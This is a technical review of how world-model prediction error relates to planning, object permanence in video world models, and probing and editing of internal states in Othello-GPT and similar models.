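In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far the size of a model's error can differ from its effect on decisions. They extended the comparison of actions by restoring a simulator to exactly the same state and trying 300 different action sequences from there. They divided the model's error into the center error, which all the sequences share, and the response error, which concerns the differences between them.

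Suppose that action L takes an object to position −1, action R takes it to +1, and the agent wants it as far to the right as possible. One model predicts 4 for L and 6 for R. Its squared error is 25 for each action, all of it center error, and an agent using it still picks R. Another model predicts 0 for both actions. Its squared error is 1 for each action, but an agent using it has no reason to prefer either one.

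The shared part can matter too. If the agent wants the object at exactly +1 and uses the model that predicts 4 and 6, it will pick L, because 4 is closer to +1.

Min and colleagues tested four kinds of world model on four tasks. Center error made up most of the total error in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. In six of those 14, replacing only the response part with the truth gave a better ranking of the action sequences than replacing only the center, even though it left more total error. In a separate study of another model, correcting the center worked better on two tasks, so neither correction is always better.

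A low total prediction error can even be a sign of failure. When Min and colleagues removed the training term that keeps one model's internal vectors spread out, its prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but it did worse on every task. The vectors had collapsed towards each other, which made the next vector easy to predict but useless for choosing an action.

*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a similar problem with a single variable. The researchers added noise to a model's estimate of a variable the agent needed to tell an active goal from an inactive one. Out of 240 episodes, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time, but the total prediction error did not reflect these differences in outcome.

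### A map written from small glimpses

Freeman and colleagues gave their agent either a complete observation or none. Sahni and Isbell (2021), in *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization*, instead let an agent see one small window at every step and choose where to place it. One of their environments, PhysEnv, is a flat world where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving enemies. The window covers 21 by 21 pixels of an 84 by 84 image, or 6.25 percent of it.

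The agent's belief is a map with the same layout as the image. A "write" network adds each glimpse to the part of the map under the window. A "step" network then uses the agent's action to update the whole map to the next time step, including objects that are out of view. A "reconstruct" network turns the map into a picture of the full state.

Training compares this picture with the real image only under the window, once after writing the glimpse and once at the next step, when the window may have moved. The networks therefore never have the full state as a target, unlike the best of the MiniPacman agents, and training can correct a wrong prediction only where the agent looks. Sahni and Isbell trained another network to position the window and rewarded it for finding places where the reconstruction was wrong.

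In a small grid world, they followed the error for each type of object during training. The system learned in this order:

- Walls came first, since they are large and do not move.
- The agent's own position followed. At one stage, over 70 percent of glimpses contained the agent, and the errors for walls and the goal rose again as the map partly forgot them.
- The goal came next, and after nearly 20,000 training steps the map could hold walls, agent and goal together.
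- Enemies came last. They move in straight lines and bounce off obstacles.

By 19,000 training steps, the reconstruction followed the agent correctly through an episode even though the window almost never returned to it. The step network receives the agent's actions, so it can calculate the new position from the old one. The reconstruction could not yet follow the enemies accurately, because the network doesn't receive their actions and has to work out their direction from several glimpses. After about 21,000 steps, the window began to stay on an enemy once it had found one, and the fully trained system kept moving objects in its map for many steps.

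The average errors for the full state were lowest when the window went to surprising places.

| How the window moves | Grid world error | PhysEnv error |
|---|---|---|
| Towards expected errors | 0.0056 | 0.0521 |
| At random | 0.0077 | 0.0614 |
| As learned from the game's reward | 0.0083 | 0.0826 |
| Always on the agent | 0.0194 | 0.1186 |

In PhysEnv, the best method's error was only 15 percent lower than that of random glances, but the reconstructions from random glances differed in having streaks and blurs where moving objects had last been seen. Sahni and Isbell conclude that the step network had not learned to update those positions properly. Some of the blur may also be correct, because one glimpse gives an enemy's position without its direction, and a randomly placed window would seldom catch the same enemy twice in quick succession. Even the exact belief would then give a blurred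 average picture.

When Sahni and Isbell tried a different reward for choosing the window, the reconstruction of what the agent had just seen became almost perfect, but the error for the full state stayed high. The write and reconstruct networks were therefore working, so the map was either losing objects after the window moved on or failing to update their positions correctly.

To test whether the map was useful, Sahni and Isbell froze it and trained an agent to play from it. In PhysEnv, among agents with a limited view, the one with the best reconstructions earned the most reward, though less than an agent that saw everything. In the grid world, all the ways of moving the window led to similar rewards, although some gave much worse reconstructions. Sahni and Isbell suggest that the agent did not need an accurate picture there because the grid was small and the enemies were simple.

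### Collisions and occlusions scored separately

The grid-world correlations and the errors for each type of object both showed faults that an average would have hidden. In 2026, several research groups applied the same idea to events such as objects touching or disappearing from view, because these are rare and hard to predict.

The average error over a recording weights the error for each kind of event by that kind's share of the frames. In the following example, contacts take up 5 percent of the frames.

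| Model | Error in ordinary frames | Error at contacts | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10 | 1.45 |
| B | 0.5 | 15 | 1.23 |

Model B has the lower average even though it predicts contacts much worse. Training that minimises the average would prefer it as well.

The 5 percent figure is realistic. In the robot tasks of *TacPAC* (2026), contact begins or ends in only 4.9 percent of the frames, but those frames account for 18.6 percent of the change in the touch signal. Most of the training signal for predicting touch therefore comes from frames in which almost nothing happens.

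In *FeelWorld*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured prediction errors for a robot that grasps chips and fruit and plugs in a USB connector. For a model that used only vision, the image error was 0.089 while the hand moved freely and 0.127 around contacts, which is 43 percent higher. When they added touch sensors and trained the model to predict contact and slipping, the errors fell to 0.046 and 0.055.

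Slipping occurred in only 0.93 percent of the frames, so a model that always predicted "no slip" would be right in 99.1 percent of them. The improved model was right in 99.7 percent. Its results on slips alone are a fairer measure. It found 85.2 percent of the slips, and 81.7 percent of its slip predictions were correct. In 10,000 frames with 93 slips, it would miss about 14 slips and raise about 18 false alarms.

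Researchers can also build the test around the difficult events. *PlayWorld* (2026) uses recordings of robots failing at tasks, because successful ones contain mostly steady, predictable contacts. *MiraBench* (2026) scores robot world models by type of failure. Severe failures were most common when something hid an object, at 87.5 and 66.7 percent on two measures. Objects passed through each other in 69 percent of cases, while severe errors in ordinary motion stayed below 14 percent. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) scored a video model at each moment after an object went out of sight. The model lost a moving object within 0.3 seconds, even though it scored 84.2 percent on a standard physics test.

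Even a balanced set of recordings can contain few frames of the critical event. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, generated equal numbers of sequences with free motion, collisions and occlusions, but the collision sequences averaged only 1.5 frames of contact out of 30. Their models, which watched objects without receiving any actions, all predicted positions better overall than a rule that assumes constant velocity. When Liu and Chen disturbed contact-related information inside the models, predictions during contact became worse. They report the increase in error rather than the error itself, so their results show that the models used this information but not how well the models predicted collisions.

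The largest gap between a model's average quality and its ability to predict a critical event comes from driving. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested video models on 100 dashcam recordings that ended in a crash. Each model received a camera image and the path the car actually took, and had to generate what followed. Half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9 and 12 percent of the scenes. A new model trained partly on accident videos did so in 86 percent. On routine driving, the new model scored about as well as the other two, or better, on standard measures of video quality.

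Vista and GEM most often avoided the crash by generating a car that left the path the researchers had given it, for example by slowing down. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, or the other vehicle changed course or vanished. The recordings used to train such models almost never end in a collision, because the drivers who make them usually brake in time. Unlike the cart-pole model, which was wrong where errors did not reduce the reward, these models were wrong about outcomes missing from their training data.

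The new model generated false collisions in 8 percent of ordinary clips from the same collection of accident videos, compared with 2 percent for each of the others. That rate is still low enough to show that the model had learned more than to expect a crash in any dashcam footage. But the ordinary clips showed routine driving, so a model that turned every near miss into a crash could also have done well. A harder test would include near misses.

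The researchers then used the predictions to choose between driving on and braking in tests where a pedestrian dummy crossed in front of a real van. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista's predictions led to the right choice every time, and the new model's did so 90 percent of the time. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model's predictions always led to braking, while Vista's did so 30 percent of the time. In one of Vista's videos, the dummy stayed at the same distance however far the van drove.

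## Video world models in which objects vanish

In some of the generated crash videos, the other vehicle vanished. Like the model in the racing game, many video world models compress each frame into a code, predict the next code, and decode the prediction into a picture. An object can be lost at any of these three stages, and the picture may look the same in each case, so a missing vehicle doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction failed.

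### Compression, prediction and decoding

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an early system of this kind. An encoder E compresses the current frame x into a code z, which had 32 numbers in their car racing game. A recurrent network P receives the code, the agent's action a and its own memory h, and gives a probability distribution over the next code. A decoder D turns any code back into a picture. One step of prediction is therefore

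z = E(x), z′ drawn from P(z, a, h), x′ = D(z′).

In a rollout, z′ goes back into P without being decoded. The agent also acts on z and h and never receives the decoded picture. If only the decoder drops an object, this misleads the researcher without affecting the agent.

Three checks can show where the object is lost. The researcher can take a frame in which the object is visible, encode it, and decode it without any prediction. The researcher can also use a probe, separate from the decoder, to test whether the frame's code contains information about the object, and then test the predicted code in the same way.

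| Where the object is lost | Picture decoded from a visible frame's code | Probe on that code | Probe on the predicted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Object missing | Fails | Fails |
| Prediction | Object present | Succeeds | Fails |
| Decoding | Object missing | Succeeds | Succeeds |

As with any decoder, a probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success.

### Why a small object is cheap to lose

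The encoder and decoder are usually trained to reproduce each frame with as little pixel error as possible, and a small object hardly affects that error. A 2-by-2-pixel ball in a 64-by-64 frame covers 4 of 4,096 pixels. If the ball is white (1) on black (0), leaving it out adds 4 to the total squared error, or about 0.001 per pixel. An error of 1/32 in the brightness of every pixel adds the same amount, since 4,096 × (1/32)² = 4. A network with limited room in its code therefore reduces its error as much by correcting a 3 percent brightness error across the frame as by drawing the ball.

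Drawing the ball reduces the error even less when the network is uncertain where the ball is. If the network can only narrow the ball down to ten separate, equally likely places, its best picture is again an average, like the two faint ghosts in the corridor, with a ball at a tenth of full brightness in each place. This picture looks almost empty and reduces the error only from 4 to 3.6.

*Dreaming* (2020) calls the problem "object vanishing" and attributes it to errors from large, uninformative textures outweighing the weak error signal from the objects. Ha and Schmidhuber had seen something similar earlier. Their encoder and decoder reproduced the irrelevant brick pattern on the walls in the shooting game Doom, but not the road tiles in a racing game where the agent earns its reward by driving over them. They trained a separate network for each game, so the contrast illustrates the problem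 but isn't a controlled comparison.

The missing tiles did the racing agent little harm. It still averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, above the 900 that counts as solving the game, probably because it needed to know where the road went but not where each tile began. The missing tiles do show, however, that pixel error does not measure how much a detail matters to the task.

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a Pong agent that scored 14 when it saw the real screen and −8 when it saw reconstructions from a standard encoder and decoder. The reconstructions mostly left out the ball. When the researchers gave more weight to errors in the regions that mattered to the agent, it scored 14 on reconstructions too. No prediction was involved, so the ball must have been lost in compression or decoding.

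The ball can also disappear from rollouts. In *Drama* (2024), the smallest version of a world model often left the ball out of its predicted frames in Breakout, while a larger version drew it in most of them. The smallest version did well in Pong, which also has a ball and paddles but lacks Breakout's rows of coloured bricks. The researchers think the simpler screen left the model more capacity to represent the ball.

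An agent's good score at Pong does not guarantee that its world model preserves the ball. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes tests of the world models behind five agents that played about as well as published results. The researchers froze each model and let a separate policy play inside it. The ball disappeared or moved wrongly, and some models responded wrongly to actions. The separate policy may have led the models into situations their own agents avoided, so these errors may not have mattered during the original training.

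### A ball that Cosmos loses while it is in view

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether video models have learned that hidden objects persist, keep their shape, move continuously and do not pass through each other. Its videos come in groups of four, two possible and two impossible. For models that predict video, the researchers measured surprise, the error between the model's prediction and what the video then showed. A model passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video than for the possible one.

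Cosmos, a video world model from Nvidia, chose correctly in 49.4 percent of cases, about the same as the 50 percent expected from guessing. People judging single videos were right 96.4 percent of the time. One possible explanation is that Cosmos does not expect objects to persist behind an obstacle.

Bordes and colleagues then decoded Cosmos's input to reconstruct the context frames it had received from a video in their simplest set, which has a fixed camera and brightly coloured objects. At two frames per second, the ball was no longer properly reconstructed after a few frames, although it was still visible in the original. At six frames per second, it lasted longer but began to vanish as it approached the obstacle. It did not reappear in the predicted video at either frame rate.

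The prediction network may therefore never have received a usable representation of the ball, so the ball's failure to return doesn't necessarily mean the network got the physics wrong. According to Xie and Alanwar, Cosmos compresses video eightfold in time and sixteenfold in each spatial direction. At two frames per second, eight frames span four seconds, and a ball can roll a long way in that time. This might explain why the slower frame rate did more damage.

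Bordes and colleagues suggest that the compression stage lost the ball because it was small, but they call this speculative. Cosmos accepts only nine frames of context, which forced them to lower the frame rate drastically, and the rendered scenes differ from its training videos. They also looked at only one example. They did not train a separate probe on the codes, so the ball may have survived compression and disappeared in decoding.

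Their results on the original IntPhys benchmark, which has simpler scenes, show how much decoding can hide. When they compared Cosmos's predictions with the real video pixel by pixel, it did no better than chance at telling possible events from impossible ones. When they compared the predicted codes with the codes of the real video, it was right about 85 percent of the time. The predictions therefore contained information that the pixel error did not reveal. The decoder may have erased objects, or it may have drawn them correctly while small errors in the background outweighed them.

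### An object lost in prediction

V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, predicts codes without turning them into pictures, so a decoder can't be the reason the model loses an object. Xie and Alanwar found that it lost a moving object within 0.3 seconds. To trace where the loss happened, they showed it a ball going into a box that then closed. For the next 3.5 seconds, a linear probe on the encoder's codes for the box detected whether the ball was inside with 91 to 100 percent accuracy. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output, detected the ball in 2 percent of scenes about half a second after the box closed, and in none after that.

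The encoder had the information, but the predictor did not carry it forward. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball goes in, so its success does not show lasting memory. Xie and Alanwar then trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on rendered scenes with boxes. Afterwards it predicted the ball in every test scene, even when the box had been closed for almost three seconds. These test scenes came from the same renderer as the training scenes, but the predictor still predicted the ball in 85 to 97 percent of scenes with backgrounds from natural video.

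With a coin in a real hand, the same model failed at an earlier stage, in the encoder. A probe on the encoder's codes detected the coin with 75 to 89 percent accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59 percent once the hand had closed. Training the predictor alone could not have restored the information the encoder had lost.

### Looking away and back

For most video generators, researchers have only the finished video to judge. *Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an object survives when the camera turns away from it and returns. In each of its 360 reference clips, something is happening to a visible object, the camera turns away while the process continues, and then the camera comes back. The researchers rendered 196 of the clips and filmed the other 164, which show physical changes such as powder pouring. A model generates its own version of each clip from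 the first frame, a text description and, if it accepts one, a camera path.

To measure whether the object came back, a detection program searches for it in every frame after the camera should have returned. The Object Reappearance Score is

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

where n is the number of those frames and pᵢ is the program's confidence in frame i, or 0 if it finds nothing. An object found in 60 frames out of 100 with a confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.54. Even a perfect video would usually score below 1, because the detector is rarely fully confident.

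Chen and colleagues also had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each video, including whether the object had kept its identity, path and state while out of view. The table gives the results for five of the ten models, with camera accuracy out of 100.

| Model | Reappearance score | Camera accuracy | Memory questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanWorldPlay | 0.582 | 69.9 | 55.6% |
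| LingBot-World | 0.381 | 37.4 | 42.1% |
| LTX-Video | 0.330 | 17.1 | 57.0% |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 0.294 | 65.2 | 29.6% |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 0.157 | 17.3 | 36.5% |

LTX-Video had the third-best reappearance score of the ten models and the best result on the memory questions, but largely because its camera hardly moved. The object never left the picture, so the videos didn't test the model's memory. The nearly still camera also produced smooth motion and consistent depth, and LTX-Video came first on three of the four general measures of video quality. It did much worse at following instructions, scoring 41.0 percent against 64.2 for LingBot-World. A fairer memory score would count only the videos in which the object went out of view.

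HunyuanWorldPlay did best among the models that followed the camera path. Stable Virtual Camera followed the path almost as accurately but brought back far fewer recognisable objects, so moving the camera correctly does not ensure memory. Matrix-Game 2.0 had the highest visual quality of all the models and the lowest reappearance score.

The reappearance score can also be too high because the detector accepts any object that matches a description. If the target is a red car, a different red car counts. A video model might even put a red car back only because the prompt mentions one. The memory questions are stricter, but they depend on the language model's judgement. Its judgements matched people's on 92.9 percent of a sample of questions about the reference clips, but generated videos with half-formed objects may be harder to judge.

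### Longer walks through newer models

*WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten interactive world models in rollouts of up to 180 seconds. A vision-language model steered the camera, choosing each movement based on what the world model had generated so far. To test memory, the researchers estimated the camera's position from the generated frames and selected views of the same place at least eight seconds apart. A vision-language model then rated how well the views agreed, from 0 to 10.

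AlayaWorld had the highest average score, 6.5, and LingBot-World the lowest, 3.8. After a short look away, the models often kept the rough layout of a scene but changed its textures and details. After a longer absence, or when the camera came back from another direction, they often generated a different scene. These scores may be too high, because the rule for selecting views does not require the camera to have looked away in between.

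Some of the changes could occur because a model drifts off course and comes back to a slightly different spot. But *WorldRoamBench* (2026) reports that models generate a different scene even when the actions prescribe an exact return along the same path.

Wang and colleagues found that recent models maintain image quality for longer, which makes their loss of memory easier to miss. The visual quality of Matrix-Game 3.0 rose slightly during its rollouts, while ratings of the content, such as whether objects were intact and scenes made geometric sense, fell by about 3 points per minute on a 10-point scale. Compared with version 2.0, it scored much better for memory of places (6.3 against 4.0) but slightly worse for how objects and scenes changed over time (3.3 against 3.6).

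Stored views may help with the first of these tasks but not the second. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), notes that most memory systems store what was visible, and only a few explicitly model what changes out of sight. If the camera turns away from a melting ice cube, a stored frame will bring back the same cube at its old size. The model needs to keep applying its dynamics to the cube while it is out of view, as the exact belief does for a hidden ghost.

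### Plausible physics inside the generator

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for physical information inside three video diffusion models, WAN, LTX and CogVideoX, rather than in the videos they generate. A diffusion model starts from random noise in the compressed space and removes it in many small steps until a clean video code remains. At each step, a transformer calculates how the code should change.

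This creates a difficulty for probing, because the model has no internal record of how it would have generated an existing video. Esmati and colleagues therefore ran the process backwards. They encoded a video, then moved its code towards noise with the update

Z(t − Δt) ≈ Z(t) − Δt · v(Z(t), t),

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean code, and v is the change that the transformer calculates. They took 100 steps and recorded the activity of every layer along the way. Then they trained a linear probe on each layer to classify videos from IntPhys and a similar benchmark, InfLevel, as physically possible or impossible. They used 60 percent of the data for training and the rest for testing.

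Probes on WAN averaged 81.27 percent accuracy across layers and types of test when the video was halfway between noise and clean. The larger LTX and CogVideoX scored lower. All three did better than the V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE encoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of videos. The smaller of the two V-JEPA 2 encoders reached 71.36 percent. Linear probes on the compressed codes that the transformer takes as input scored 50 percent, which is chance.

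The transformer computes its activity from the compressed code, so it cannot add information about the video. Esmati and colleagues conclude that it constructs the physical signal, but it would be more exact to say that it makes the signal accessible to a linear probe.

The lead over V-JEPA 2 also depends on the measure. Averaging over layers counts a model's weak layers as well as its best one. Bordes and colleagues measured surprise on pairs of IntPhys videos, an easier task than judging single videos. On that test, a larger V-JEPA 2 scored 87.2 percent and an earlier V-JEPA scored 98.3 percent.

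For a ball flying along a parabola, linear decoders also recovered the starting position from all three diffusion models with an R² of at least 0.99. They recovered the starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 from WAN and at least 0.99 from the other two. But on the harder IntPhys 2 benchmark, all the models, including the encoders, scored only about 55 to 68 percent.

The method's accuracy depends on how closely the reversed process follows the model's own path. With 20 steps instead of 100, WAN's average accuracy fell from 82 to 57 percent, although the reconstructed video was only slightly worse. A good reconstruction therefore did not guarantee that the intermediate internal states were the right ones to probe.

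Esmati and colleagues argue that such models encode more physics than their videos show. MemoBench tested models from the same three families, and none scored above 0.33 for reappearance. But the two results come from different tasks. The probes read the model's response to a complete video, in which the object had already returned or failed to return. In MemoBench, the model had to generate the object's return itself. A model could therefore recognise an impossible disappearance and still lose track of an object in a video it is generating.

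The probe also classifies only the video as a whole and does not locate the hidden object. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that linear decoding does not show that a model represents physical laws. When they added noise to one layer at a time during generation, the layers where noise most affected plausibility were often not those where the probes worked best. Editing tests are needed to check whether a model uses a particular piece of decoded information.

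### When the picture misleads

A model may still represent an object that is missing from the picture. After V-JEPA 2's predictions had come to favour an empty scene, they still differed measurably from its predictions for scenes that had never contained the ball. Some trace of the ball had survived, but it was too weak to make the predictions favour a scene containing it.

An object's return does not prove that the model kept such a trace. In an example from *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026), a world model predicts a robot moving an object into a basket over 64 steps. The object is missing from the pictures between steps 28 and 40 and reappears only in the basket. The pictures alone don't show whether the model kept track of the object without drawing it or had learned that such recordings end with an object in the basket.

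A convincing picture can also lead a researcher to credit a model with a memory it lacks. Xie and Alanwar tested Cosmos on a ball inside a moving box by comparing the probabilities it gave to two continuations, one with the ball in the box when it opened and one without. The evidence for the ball was about 20 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) stronger than for a box that had never held one. That difference could be mistaken for memory, but the evidence was no stronger than in scenes where the ball had left the frame just as the box closed. Cosmos predicted a ball somewhere in the scene but had not kept track of it in the box. It passed both comparisons only when the box stayed still.

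## Othello, moving discs and Atari: whether the model uses the decoded state

If a probe can recover a ball's position from a model's belief, the belief contains that information, but the model may not use it to make predictions. To test whether it does, researchers change the belief so that it describes a slightly different world. The variable is editable if the model's predictions then change to match that world.

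### Energy that a network encodes but does not use

A network can encode a quantity merely because that quantity follows from others the network needs. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the network's internal vector with an R² of 1.00. But the network needs only the current angle and speed to predict the next ones, and those two values also determine the energy.

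Liao and Cao tested whether the network used the energy by taking its value from another vector, h_d, and putting it into the current vector h:

h′ = h + [(u · h_d) − (u · h)] u,

where u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If the network used this value, a larger difference in energy should have produced a larger change in the prediction. The correlation between the two was −0.01, and the swap had about a third of the effect of a swap along a random direction.

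Liao and Cao then trained a new output on the same frozen vectors to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy. The correlation for this output was 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. The second result is less surprising than the first, since an output trained to report something equivalent to energy has to get it from those vectors.

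### Balls and paddles in Atari world models

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion. Zhang read the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory and trained probes on 10,000 frames per game. The table gives the R² of the best linear probes for Breakout. A negative R² means the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

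| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |

The paddle scores are weak evidence about the models, because the raw pixels alone give the paddle's position almost perfectly. The ball scores are more informative, but IRIS's single-frame compressor already gave the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83, and the transformer raised this only to 0.85. The result therefore shows mainly that compression preserved the position of a visible ball. Zhang did not probe the ball's velocity, which a model needs to predict where the ball will go.

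The ball's height was harder to recover. The probe's R² was 0.58, so its typical error was still about 65 percent of the error from guessing the average. In Pong, which has no bricks, the probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of up to 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

The random model is a doubtful baseline. Its score for the paddle was −1.14, although the paddle's position is easy to read from the pixels and random networks usually preserve much of their input. The probe may have overfitted. A nonlinear probe on the raw pixels would have been a stronger comparison for the ball.

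Zhang then pushed IRIS's internal vectors along the probes' directions and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for each ball coordinate and for the paddle. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses the decoded positions.

But almost any direction could pass this test. For a small push of size α, the KL divergence is roughly cα², where c depends on the direction. If the pushes are evenly spaced from zero, the correlation between α and cα² is √(15/16), or about 0.97, for any positive c. A random direction would therefore give about the same correlation, and Zhang doesn't report a comparison with one.

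At a push of 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, which Zhang interprets as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But without random pushes for comparison, we can't tell whether 0.002 is more than any disturbance would cause. The same push may also change the decoded paddle position more than the decoded ball position. Most importantly, the divergence measures only how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

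### The board inside Othello-GPT

With a board game, researchers can check whether a prediction changed correctly, because the rules determine the right answer for any altered position. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

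In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on sequences of legal moves. The board is the hidden state, but the moves determine it completely, so the exact belief contains no uncertainty. A nonlinear probe recovered the contents of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

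Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's internal vectors until the probe decoded one disc as the opposite colour. They compared the network's most likely next moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrong or missing move as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

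Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represents the board more simply. Linear probes had done badly at telling black discs from white, but they reached 99.6 percent accuracy at telling the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Adding the probe's direction to the internal vectors was enough to change a disc's owner, and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reported that seven different language models trained on Othello also learned the layout of the board.

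### Comparing an edited model with an edited simulator

These experiments left open whether editing worked because of the network or the game. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) varied the environment and kept the network and its training almost unchanged. Each model was a transformer with eight blocks and about 25 million weights, trained on 18 million sequences.

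For each test, they changed one thing in the simulator, such as the colour of a disc, and calculated what the simulator would produce next. They then made the same change to the model's belief and compared the model's prediction with the simulator's new output. They edited the belief in two main ways.

The first is steering, which starts from the model's current belief z and moves it until a probe reports the desired state s*. For a linear probe Wz + b, the edit is

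z* = z + αW⁺(s* − Wz − b),

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. With α = 1, this is the smallest change that makes the probe report s* exactly. For a nonlinear probe, Brodjian and colleagues used repeated gradient steps, as Li and colleagues had done.

The other method trains a network g, called an inverse map, to predict the model's belief from the simulator's state, then replaces the belief in one layer with z* = g(s*). Both methods used ordinary pairs of beliefs and simulator states, with no examples of edited predictions.

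The main score, the Edit Index, covers only the parts of the output that the edit should change:

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new),

where d_old is the distance from the model's prediction to the original simulator's output, and d_new is the distance to the edited simulator's output. The score is −1 if the prediction still matches the original world and +1 if it matches the edited one. A prediction at a distance of 0.3 from the original and 0.1 from the edited output scores +0.5.

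An edit can change the right part of a prediction while damaging the rest. Brodjian and colleagues therefore also measured fidelity, the fraction by which the edit reduces the error over the whole output. They counted an edit as successful if its index was at least 0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) similarly combines two scores, because an intervention that does nothing leaves all other information intact.

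### Simpler rules make Othello harder to edit

Brodjian and colleagues made three simpler versions of Othello by changing where players may place discs, whether trapped discs change colour, or both. Under "adjacent" placement, a player may put a disc next to any of their own, including diagonally. The table gives the results for changing the colour of one disc after 20 moves. Decodability is the fraction by which a linear probe's error rate is lower than that of always guessing each square's most common content.

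| Rules | Decodability from the model | Decodability from the move list | Linear steering | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | 0.792 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent, with flips | 0.947 | 0.888 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

A probe could read the board from every model, and it did best where editing failed completely. Poor prediction does not explain the failures, because each model had closed at least 99 percent of the gap between a guess that ignores the moves and the best possible prediction.

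In the last row, placement is standard and discs never flip, so every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order and a disc's square determines its colour. Decoding is perfect even from an untrained network. The model never has to represent colour separately from position, and its training data contain nothing about what would happen if a disc had the other colour.

Under rules with adjacent placement and no flips, colour still affects which moves are legal, but each disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it. A probe can recover the board from the list of moves just as well as from the model. The model could therefore look up the relevant moves each time it makes a prediction, without assembling a board. Under the standard rules, each move flips 2.2 discs on average, so a disc's colour depends on the history in a much more complicated way. This makes it more worthwhile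 for the model to work out the board once and use it for the prediction.

Brodjian and colleagues describe this with the "causal state", the smallest summary of the history that keeps everything useful for predicting the future. Two histories have the same causal state if they imply the same probabilities for everything that may follow. The causal state can be smaller than the exact belief. They suggest that when the rules are complicated, fewer summaries are simpler than the board and predict equally well. Four versions of one game illustrate this idea but cannot establish a general rule, especially as the versions also differ in difficulty.

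### Discs that a map can move but a probe cannot

The second environment, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs of different brightness move in straight lines at constant speed across a flat area. An observer at one end sees only a row of 128 pixels, one for each ray spreading out across the area. Each pixel shows the brightness of the nearest disc its ray hits. The observer can judge distance only from how many rays a disc covers and which disc hides the other.

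The simulator's state consists of the position and velocity of both discs. An edit moves one disc to a random free place and leaves both velocities unchanged. Brodjian and colleagues also tested models with fewer rays and a version in which discs vanish for up to 12 frames, so the model has to keep track of their positions while they are hidden.

| Rayworld version | Decodability, trained model | Decodability, untrained model | Linear steering | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
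|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 rays | 0.872 | 0.738 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| 128 rays, vanishing discs | 0.907 | 0.608 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| 8 rays | 0.886 | 0.883 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| 5 rays | 0.850 | 0.855 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

In every version, the inverse map succeeded and steering failed. After a linear edit with α = 1, the probe's output matched the new position exactly, but the disc in the predicted frame did not move.

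A belief with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, shows how this can happen. Suppose both store a disc's position, but the model uses only h₁ to predict the next frame. A probe that reads only h₂ will decode the position perfectly. Steering along that probe changes h₂, so the probe decodes the new position, but the prediction stays the same because the model uses the position stored in h₁. An inverse map would set both numbers and change the prediction.

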